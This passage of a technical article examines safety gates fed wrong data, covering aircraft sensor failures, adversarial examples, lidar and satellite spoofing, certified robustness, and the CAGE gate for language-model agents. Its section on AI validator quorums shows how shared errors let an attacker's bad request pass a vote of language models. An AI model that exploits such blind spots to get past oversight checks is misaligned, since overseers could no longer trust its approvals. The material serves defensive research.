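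The data were measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers push the nose down. Each computer received three values of the angle and processed them as follows.

1. It compared each value with the median of the three, 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, the computer stopped using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
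2. To fly the aircraft, it normally used the average of values 1 and 2, and limited how fast this average could change.
3. If value 1 or 2 jumped too far from the median, the computer ignored both and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it took the current average of values 1 and 2 once, without limiting the change or checking for a new jump. It then returned to step 2.

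This handled most faults well. A single short spike ended before step 4, and a lasting fault made the computer reject the unit after one second, also before step 4. But if one spike started the 1.2-second hold and another was present when the hold ended, the computer accepted the later spike as true. Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computer never rejected the unit.

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation. The computer averaged the real angle, about 2.3 degrees, with the spike of 50.6 degrees and used the result, about 26 degrees. In response, it moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees nose-down. The second spike lasted only about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, but the limit on changes, meant to keep spikes out, made the false value fall slowly. The pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

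A plain median would have ignored the spikes, since the other two units were working correctly. Airbus did not use one because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right of the fuselage, while sensor 1 was on the left, so air flowing at an angle could cause the same error in both right-hand sensors. On a test flight in December 1991, those two sensors were temporarily wrong together, and an earlier version of the rule rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold when it redesigned the rule to fix this.

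The backup computers didn't help either. Each flight computer did its calculations in two separate channels, with software written by different teams, but both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. Small timing differences between the channels did trigger a fault message, and other computers took over. These computers used the same rule, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again while a backup was controlling it.

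ATSB found that the spikes probably occurred because the faulty unit attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. Airbus's safety assessment had identified simultaneous failure of two units as the only way wrong angles could cause such a pitch-down, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus had also considered spikes from one unit, but concluded that the rule could handle them. By the end of 2009, the aircraft type and its sister model had flown about 28 million hours, with this one known case. That suggests a rate closer to 36 in a billion, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. The calculation for two failing units may well have been right, but one faulty unit was enough to cause the pitch-down. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus has since redesigned the rule so that wrong data from any one unit doesn't affect it.

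### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but an automatic system called MCAS used only one of them at a time. When that sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down and could do so repeatedly. False readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

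Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS from acting if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which one is right. MCAS can reasonably switch off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but a system that has to keep working needs a third source.

### The A320 recall

Data can also go wrong after it has reached the computer. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of US accident records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, says the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds and probably happened as control switched between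 two of the computers that move the elevators.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Industry sources put the number of affected jets at about 6,000, more than half of the global A320 fleet (The National, *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025). Airbus warned operators that in the worst case the elevators could move enough to overstress the aircraft (AeroInside, *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*). The fix was to revert the affected computers from software version L104 to the earlier L103+. Airbus later said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change (Flying, *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*).

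A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or back. The program then runs correctly but uses a value that did not come from any sensor. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that aircraft designers deal with this mainly by voting. Three channels do the same calculation, and the two correct results outvote the corrupted one. Software can add a second defence. For the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels's team kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, and restored a corrupted copy from the others.

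Voting works well against bit flips because one particle affects only one channel. It is still unclear why the A320 was vulnerable. Daniels suspects that the new software added a function that the other channels didn't check and that lacked protected copies of its data, but he calls this a guess. When he wrote in May 2026, US investigators had not finished their work and had listed the software's design only as a possible contributing factor.

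### Faults with a common cause

Suppose three sources are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. If instead a tenth of each source's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, a majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often. Using seven sources lowers this only to 0.10%, because the common cause still occurs that often.

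Engineers once hoped to get independent errors in software by having separate teams write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, working separately from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

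In the published counts, an average version failed on 702 inputs in a million. A majority vote among three versions picked at random would have failed on about 37, or 19 times fewer. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Using separate teams therefore helped, but someone who multiplied the versions' failure rates would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate more than thirtyfold. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

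Data sources can also fail together for more ordinary reasons. Four price feeds may get their figures from the same supplier, several monitoring tools may read the same database, and language models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text. In the example with seven reports, the median tolerates three false ones. If one supplier provides four of the seven, a single fault at that supplier is enough to set the median.

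A gate with access to the provenance of its reports can allow for this by reducing each supplier's reports to one value before comparing suppliers. Suppose the supplier with four feeds reports 50 on all of them, and the other three suppliers report 101, 102 and 103. The gate then compares 50, 101, 102 and 103, and the middle two values both come from honest suppliers. This method wastes information if the four feeds are separate measurements. It also can't correct for unrecorded dependence, which is likely with models' training data.

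### AI validators that are wrong together

Some proposed safeguards let a group of language models vote on what an agent may do. He and Yu describe a request to give a software account write access to a company's live systems. Several AI validators examine the request, follow the voting protocol and sign their approval, but the change breaks a rule that keeps those systems isolated. He and Yu call this the "honest quorum problem", where a validator is honest if it follows the protocol, even if its judgment is wrong.

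They add two quantities to the usual count of f liars among N validators. Let e be the largest number of honest validators that will wrongly approve the same bad request, and u the largest number that will fail to approve a good one. Each bound holds with some stated probability. The number of signatures q that an approval needs must then meet three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that bad requests fail
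- 2q − N > f, so that two contradictory decisions can't both pass
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that good requests can pass.

With ten validators, f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, the gate can require six or seven signatures. If e is 6, the first condition requires at least eight and the third allows at most seven, so no threshold works. Adding copies of the same model doesn't help if they approve the same bad requests, because each copy raises e as well as N. The second condition doesn't include e, so honest validators that make the same mistake can produce consistent records of a bad decision.

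Suppose each of ten validators wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, and an approval needs six signatures. If their errors are independent, about 0.015% of bad requests pass. If 2% of bad requests exploit a weakness that all ten share, at least 2% pass, more than a hundred times as many, even if each validator still wrongly approves only 10% of them. He and Yu prove that the share of bad requests that pass is at least the probability of a shared error when that error affects enough validators to approve a request on their own.

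They also prove that no rule based only on counting votes can guarantee that approved requests are valid, because validators that are right and validators that are wrong can produce the same signatures. Any gate's guarantee depends on its input being true, and here the input is a set of opinions. The theorem doesn't establish how often real validators fail together. He and Yu cite research in which polling language models about the truth of a claim sometimes did no better than asking once and could amplify shared misconceptions.

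To address this, He and Yu propose adding a deterministic validity check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a measured bound on e. Measuring that bound takes many tests because the errors that matter are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a group wrongly passes fewer than one bad request in a thousand, an operator would need to test it on about 3,000 known bad requests and see it reject them all. He and Yu recommend repeating the calibration whenever a model changes, and typically every 30 days. They also warn that an average over ordinary requests doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the unusual ones that fool the group.

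Their voting protocol introduces another common cause by giving every validator the same package of evidence. An approval counts only if it refers to that exact package. This prevents the gate from combining votes about different data, but a false package can mislead every validator at once. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that an operator who wants a vote to catch false data should vary what the validators read before varying the validators themselves.

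## Neural-network perception and what a formal proof covers

Gates often depend on facts that no meter measures directly. A self-driving car's rule for stop signs can be a single line of code, but the car must first determine from a camera image whether there is a stop sign ahead. It usually does this with a neural network, a program that calculates its answer using millions of numerical weights fitted to labelled examples during training. If the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the rule runs correctly on that incorrect input and the car drives on.

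### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers fail by changing pictures too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total score is above zero. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. Lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one makes all the changes push the score down, by a total of

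e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a linear classifier scores a picture with 10,000 pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1, using weights of either 0.01 or −0.01. The absolute weights add up to 100, so changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1. A score of 0.8 becomes −0.2, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.01. Tests with random noise therefore reveal little about what an attacker can do. Most neural networks aren't linear, but many are close to linear over such small changes.

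Removing random sampling doesn't protect a neural network against manipulated images. An image classifier usually has no sampling to remove, and the same altered file gives the same wrong answer every time. With a language model that accepts pictures, temperature zero changes only how the model picks a word from its scores. Suppose an altered picture gives the wrong answer a 60% probability and the right answer 40%. A model that samples is wrong 60% of the time, but at temperature zero it is always wrong. If the percentages were reversed, it would always be right at temperature zero. As with any deterministic gate, an attacker with a copy of the system can find out in advance which pictures will work.

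### Attacks on real sensors

An attacker beside the road has to alter the scene or the signal because they can't edit the car's image files. This is harder because distance, angle and lighting change as the car approaches. In 2025 a team led by Ningfei Wang tested published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One reason was that many of the cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection during the whole approach. Adding a false sign is easier because a single detection is enough.

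Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, has also proved vulnerable in realistic conditions. Takami Sato and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could hide objects from the lidar of a car moving at 60 km/h, with a success rate of at least 96%, and could attack from 110 metres away. A car can limit the damage by treating an area with no laser returns as unknown rather than empty, and by requiring a camera or radar to confirm that the road is clear. But the car will then also slow down when the lidar loses returns for harmless reasons.

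Many vehicles depend on satellite positioning, which involves no neural network. The signals are weak at ground level, and for decades civilian receivers could not check who had sent them. Europe's Galileo system launched an operational service to authenticate its navigation messages in July 2025. Authentication exposes forged messages, but an attacker can still record real signals and rebroadcast them late, which makes the receiver miscalculate its distance from the satellites. Wheel sensors and accelerometers can reveal a sudden false jump in position, but a slow drift is harder to catch.

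### Limiting a network's sensitivity

A certificate for a neural network is a proof that its answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the one it received. One way to get such a proof is to limit how sensitive the network can be. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if changing its input by d never changes its output by more than K × d. In the linear example, K is 100 when d is the largest change to any pixel. A score of 0.8 therefore can't reach zero until some pixel changes by at least 0.008, which is the certificate's radius.

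Suppose a network scores several possible answers, and the highest score leads the next by M. If moving the input a distance d changes each score by at most K × d, the lead shrinks by at most 2K × d, so the answer can't change within a distance of M/(2K) from the original input.

The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, which is too large to certify anything useful. Designers therefore build each layer so that it can't enlarge a change. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, producing a certificate then takes only as much computation as one ordinary run of the network. But a network that can't react strongly to small changes is worse at telling similar pictures apart.

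Certified accuracy measures this trade-off. It is the share of test pictures that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given distance. The standard test, CIFAR-10, consists of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The next table gives results for a network called BRONet. The CIFAR-10 figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and the figures for two harder tests come from *LipNeXt* (2026).

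| Test | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories) | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of these values. If the change is spread evenly over them, a distance of 36/255 changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step, where 255 steps cover the full range. The largest distance in the table, spread the same way, changes each value by about two steps.

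*LipNeXt* extends the approach to billion-parameter networks and beats earlier designs on nearly every measure. One exception is CIFAR-10 at a distance of 108/255, where the best result still belongs to AOL, a 2022 network that certifies a correct answer for only 49.0% of the small pictures.

### Calculating bounds layer by layer

Bound propagation certifies a network after training. It starts with a range for each input and calculates, one layer at a time, which outputs are possible.

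A simple example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), whose output is p + q. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 2 and the proof fails. This method ignores that p and q can't both be large. A better method bounds each neuron with a formula in x: p is at most (x + 1)/2 and q is at most (1 − x)/2. These formulas add up to 1 for every x, so the output never exceeds 1 and the proof succeeds.

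When the formulas are still too loose, a verifier splits the problem into cases, here x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. Each neuron is a straight line in each case, so the bounds become exact. But every further neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that the general problem is NP-complete and that verification is slow.

Their method is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 round in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. Seven tools finished, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) announced the next round for July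 2026 in Lisbon.

One set of verification tasks covers 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation. With so few inputs, a proof can cover a whole range of situations. Early attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each task.

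Image networks are much harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. They classified about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifiers had to prove that changing each colour value by up to 1/255 would not alter the classification. Another network had 138 million weights, but some of the tasks for it allowed changes to only a single pixel.

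Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 results that *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* collects, a method called SABR certifies 62.6% of pictures against changes of 2/255 to every value. Against changes of 8/255, it certifies 35.3%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 79.5% to 52.0%. BRONet classified only 21.0% of pictures correctly when researchers attacked it with changes of 8/255 to every value. The total distance of such a change is about 12 times the smallest in the paper's table, so BRONet's certificates don't cover it.

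The verifier can have bugs too. The 2025 competition therefore included tasks with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof had to be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that the certifying program itself is correct. Its certified accuracy on handwritten digits was only 0.3 percentage points below the best result from unproven certifiers, but on CIFAR-10 it trailed the most advanced networks by about 30 points.

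### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a network's weights, so it also works on networks too large for the other methods. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every input value, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the winner can't change within a distance of

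(s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function Φ in the approval formula for noisy reports. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

Moving a picture by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the most likely answer from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s) and raises the runner-up's from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/s). In the example, both probabilities are 50% at d = 0.64, so the original answer stays the most likely at any smaller distance.

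The system has to estimate pA by sampling, which is slow. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius grows only to 1.9. More noise would also increase the radius, but only if the network could still recognise the picture. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 already hides most of the detail in an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

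A developer can make the vote deterministic by reusing the same noise. But the theorem concerns probabilities over all possible noise, so an attacker who knew the fixed noise might find a nearby picture that changed the vote on those copies.

### What lies outside the radius

All three methods prove something about pictures close to the one the camera delivered, but they don't establish that the network's answer is right. A method can certify a wrong answer with a large radius. Researchers can count correct answers on CIFAR-10 because people have labelled the pictures, but a moving car has no labels for the road ahead.

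Physical changes also easily exceed the certified distance. A white sticker over a black patch of 4 × 4 pixels covers less than 2% of the picture, but it changes 48 colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of about 6.9. This is 49 times the smallest distance in the table. If someone holds a photograph of an empty road in front of the camera, the network can correctly certify that the photograph shows an empty road even when the real road is not empty.

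Adding a model of the camera is one way to connect the proof to the world. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition task in which an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A second neural network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check the steering for a range of positions instead of only for images close to a single picture. But this proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce an image of a puddle hiding the centre line, the proof doesn't apply when there is one on the taxiway.

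### The debate over provable safety

The same difficulty is central to a debate about much more capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would rest on a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The model should include every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, overstate the uncertainty. The paper argues that testing can't replace such a guarantee, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds.

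In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is "the only path" to controlled artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. In their proposal, drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips would operate only with a proof that the action met a formal specification. Although proofs are hard to find, they are easy to check, and one checker for general mathematics takes only 300 lines of code. They expect most deployed programs not to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached. Rashie's 2026 proposal to require a Lean proof for every trade applies the same idea to a much narrower problem.

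Replacing networks with ordinary code would make programs easier to analyse, but the code would still have to identify what is in front of the camera. Critics of provable safety base their main objection on this problem. They argue that proofs apply to symbols, and that someone has to establish that the symbols match the world. They cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of its landing computer for errors, but the proof did not cover the descent itself or a defective transistor.

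Critics also doubt that anyone can measure the initial conditions well enough. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require an enormous amount of data about that person's body, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. A buyer with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser would still have to confirm that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

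Supporters reply that a world model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. A model that only requires a temperature to stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45, and that may be all the proof needs. Poor measurements then widen the range of possibilities without making the proof false. A DNA synthesiser could check each order against a list of approved sequences without simulating a human body. Supporters would also monitor the system after deployment and switch to a simple backup whenever observations contradicted the model.

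Using a range of values answers the objection about exact measurement, but it works better for a power grid than for a conversation. In an open-ended setting, a range wide enough to be certain to contain the true value may be too wide to allow any useful action. A guarantee that depends on assumptions gives engineers a good reason to check them, so some critics' objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring unnecessary is weaker.

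Rafy's simulated power grid is a small working example of this design, with a grid model, a list of forbidden outcomes and a program that checks each command. The program ran its checks correctly but approved unsafe commands because its figures for loads and line capacities were wrong. Xia's independent meters, a form of the monitoring that supporters recommend, prevented most unsafe approvals under the original attack but led to more refusals.

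Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, reach a conclusion close to the critics' view about systems that rely on learned perception. Engineers can be highly confident that a guard that checks a self-driving car's decisions works as designed, but the guard relies on the car's perception system, whose accuracy nobody can assure. They suggest backing up the guard with simpler ones that have their own sensors, such as an emergency brake with a radar. Such a brake can stop the car harshly for no good reason and may cause a rear-end collision. In the longer term, they favour perception systems that predict what the sensors should show next and treat a large error as a warning.

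### Driving rules that are safe if the sensors are right

Self-driving cars are a concrete test of this debate because they already have a formal safety rule. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which sets out what a careful driver must do, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else. RSS does not promise that a car sharing the road with human drivers will never be in an accident, an idea the paper dismisses as "Utopia".

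Its simplest rule covers one car following another in the same lane. Let the rear car travel at speed v and the front car at speed u. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The rear car takes time t to respond, accelerates at a rate a during that time, and then brakes at a rate b or more. It stays behind the front car if the gap is larger than

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

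The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 1 second, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 20 + 1 + 48.4 − 25 = 44.4 metres.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how a car can use such a rule with unverified driving software. This software stays in control while the gap is large enough. When the gap becomes too small, a monitor switches control to a simple program that carries out the prescribed response, here braking. The monitor switches back once there is room to spare. The proof covers only the rule and the response, so the driving software can be a neural network of any size.

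This supports the case for formal methods, because the proof replaces the vague question of whether a complicated program drives safely with a short list of quantities that engineers can test separately. But the critics are right that the result depends on those quantities being accurate. Suppose the gap is 50 metres and the car in front is moving at 15 metres per second, but the perception system reports 20. The rule requires 44.4 metres at the reported speed, so it accepts the gap. At the true speed it would require 55.3 metres, so the cars can collide in the worst case even though the calculation was correct. If someone has hidden the front car from the lidar and no other sensor detects it, the monitor has no gap to check.

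Road conditions cause a similar problem. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while the car in front is on a dry road, the safe gap grows from 44 to 117 metres. A car could always keep 117 metres, but *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that few people would want a car that always drove for the worst case. A more practical car has to estimate how slippery the road is, which adds another report that can be wrong.

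Work on RSS acknowledges these conditions. *Vision Zero* (2019) promises formal guarantees if everyone on the road follows the rules, and lists sensing errors, hardware failures and software bugs among the remaining causes of accidents. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) even states the assumption that no comet hits the road. Some participants in the wider debate have suggested that every claim of provable safety should include its assumptions, so that people can judge progress by the number of assumptions engineers remove. By this standard, RSS has made real progress on driving decisions and very little on perception.

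The remaining evidence about perception has to come from testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million miles without a test driver intervening suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. For 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three in a million miles. They also suggest combining different sensors, such as cameras and radar, though this helps less when something like heavy rain affects both.

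## Approving an action only if every plausible input makes it safe

An ordinary gate approves an action that would be safe if the report were accurate. A robust gate approves it only if it would be safe in every state that the report could plausibly stand for. If U(r) is the set of those states, the robust rule is:

approve a only if a is safe in every state x in U(r).

Every approved action is safe as long as the true state is in U(r), because the gate approves an action only if it is safe in every state in U(r).

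### When the error has a limit

The simplest case involves one number and a limit L. Suppose the report r never understates the true value x by more than b, so x ≤ r + b. If the gate approves only when r ≤ L − b, then for every approved action

x ≤ r + b ≤ (L − b) + b = L.

The proof uses only the size of the error, so it covers errors from noise, delay or manipulation. It also holds however often an agent retries and however many options a planner searches, which isn't true of a margin sized for random noise. With a limit of 100 and b = 4, a planner can try thousands of options, and none that the gate approves will exceed 100.

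The guarantee fails if the error can exceed b. The gate in this example approves reports up to 96, so a client who can hide 6 can get a request with a true value of 102 approved, and one who can hide 50 can get 146 approved.

The bound therefore has to come from something the reporter can't influence. If a motor turns at no more than 2 degrees per second, it can't have moved more than 10 degrees since a correct reading 5 seconds ago, regardless of what the reporter claims. A client's promise to report within 4 of the true value provides no such bound. Gaussian noise doesn't either, because it has no largest possible value.

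### Two errors that are harmless separately

Records often contain labels as well as numbers, and a label can determine which limit applies. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies language-model agents that act on such records. In one example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record lists the score's source as a credit check, which has a limit of 0.60. But the label may be out of date, and the score may have come from a sanctions screen, which has a limit of 0.52. The score may also have drifted by up to 0.10 since the tool produced it.

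Neither error alone makes the approval unsafe, but both together can. If only the score is wrong, the true score is at most 0.56, which is under the limit of 0.60. If only the label is wrong, the correct limit is 0.52, and the score of 0.46 is still under it. If both are wrong, the true score can be 0.56, which is over the correct limit of 0.52.

Delattre and colleagues prove that separate checks for wrong labels and wrong numbers don't add up to a check for both. Let q be the limit under the stated label, q − Δ the limit under the other label, and ε the largest drift. A score x passes the drift check if x ≤ q − ε and the label check if x ≤ q − Δ. It is unsafe under the combination if x > q − Δ − ε. All three conditions hold for every score in the interval

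q − Δ − ε < x ≤ min(q − ε, q − Δ),

which has length min(Δ, ε). In the example, these are the scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50.

Control engineers have found a similar problem. In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2022) warn that a state estimator and a controller designed separately may not keep a system safe when used together, even without disturbances.

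CAGE checks the combinations directly:

1. List every label that the record could have if at most one labelling error had occurred.
2. For each label, test whether the action stays safe for every possible drift in the numbers.
3. Approve only if the action passes under every label.

In the example, the first test gives 0.46 + 0.10 = 0.56, which is under 0.60. The second compares 0.56 with 0.52 and fails, so CAGE sends the transaction to a human. The lists are short, with 8 to 18 labels in the settings tested.

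### Three ways to test each label

The exact test applies when the policy consists of linear limits, w·x ≤ B, where x lists the numbers in the record and w their weights. If the numbers can drift by a total distance of at most ε, the worst case adds ε times the length of w, so the test is

w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ B.

Suppose the rule is 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 5 and the recorded values are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.7. The left side is then 4.6. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so a drift of 0.10 in the inputs can add up to 0.5. The gate blocks the action because the left side could reach 5.1, which is over the limit.

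When nobody has written the policy as code, CAGE trains a neural network on labelled examples. The second test uses a network with limited sensitivity (a Lipschitz constant of 1), as in some certificates for image classifiers, and approves if the score exceeds the approval threshold by more than 0.10. The third test uses randomised smoothing, so it works with any network. It classifies 2,000 noisy copies of the record under each label and approves if at least 90% would still be judged safe after the worst possible drift.

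The proofs from the second and third tests apply to the network, which may have learned the policy incorrectly. The third test also has a small chance of error on each decision, and these chances add up. It approved 12% of the requests that were safe in every plausible state, but this fell to 3.5% when the total chance of error was kept to 1% over a thousand decisions, and to 0.5% when it was kept to 1% over a million.

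### Measured approvals and refusals

Delattre and colleagues applied a policy they had written to 10,000 records based on real card transactions. Of these, 6,032 were safe as reported but unsafe in at least one plausible state. The next table shows how many of the 6,032 each check approved.

| Check | Approved |
|---|---|
| The policy applied to the record as it stands | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 92% |
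| Same model, told which errors were possible | 44% on average |
| CAGE with the exact test | 0% |
| CAGE with the limited-sensitivity network | 1.5% |
| CAGE with noisy copies | 0% |

The first figure is true by definition, because the test used only records that the policy would approve. It doesn't mean that real labels are often wrong. The language model's approval rate depended heavily on wording, ranging from 0 to 100% across three versions of the same instruction. A larger model at temperature zero approved 62% under one version and none under the other two, so removing random sampling didn't make it reliable.

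The 1.5% comes from a network that had learned the policy imperfectly. Of the actions it approved in the run, 8.2% were unsafe in some plausible state. The exact test's result of zero follows from the proof, but some of the other zeros in the paper are based on few cases. One setting had only eight approvals, so the true error rate there could be as high as 32%.

The gate also worked on real software, an open-source engine for detecting money laundering called Marble. In 100 cases where the worst plausible error occurred, Marble on its own recorded all 100 unsafe approvals. With CAGE in front of it, Marble recorded none, and CAGE still approved all 100 safe requests in the test.

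It is unclear how often this problem arises in practice. Some real limits do depend on a label. Under one French housing scheme, for example, the income ceiling differs between zones by roughly €5,000 to €35,000, depending on the household. But the zone describes the applicant's situation, not which program produced the record. Delattre and colleagues examined 31 candidate tools from public registries and found none with a documented limit that depended on the source of the data.

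### Errors outside the set

CAGE assumes that at most one label is wrong and that the numbers drift by at most 0.10. When an attacker could shift the numbers by 0.11, 5% of CAGE's approvals were unsafe in a finance test and 8% in a server-monitoring test. When the attacker could shift them by 0.50, nearly all approvals were unsafe. With two wrong labels, 13% were unsafe in the finance test and 30% in the server-monitoring test.

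The guarantee also doesn't cover invented records. When a compromised source sent a false record 0.20 away from the true one, CAGE refused the action. At 0.40 it approved 28% of such actions, and at about 0.68 it approved all of them. Some accidental faults are just as large. If a cache returns another customer's record, the numbers almost always differ by more than 0.10, so a separate identity check has to catch the error.

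Delattre and colleagues chose the limit of 0.10 by injecting faults into test software and measuring the errors that remained after ordinary validation. The 95th percentile of these errors was about 0.08 to 0.095. With old data, the 95th percentile for transactions on the same card exceeded 0.10 after about 10 seconds. Unsafe approvals rose from 1.8% with data up to a minute old to 7.1% with data up to 120 days old, so the researchers recommend recalculating the score when the agent acts.

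### Braking with an uncertain distance

A moving system needs this kind of check continuously, because a state that is safe now can soon lead to an unsafe one. Control engineers often use a barrier function h(x), which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the gap minus the car's stopping distance.

The controller may let h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The condition is

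A(x) + B(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where u is the command, such as how hard to brake. A(x) is how fast h would change without any command, and B(x)u is what the command adds. The function α increases with h and is zero at h = 0, so at the edge of the safe region h can't fall any further. If the driver's command breaks the condition, a safety filter replaces it with the closest one that satisfies it.

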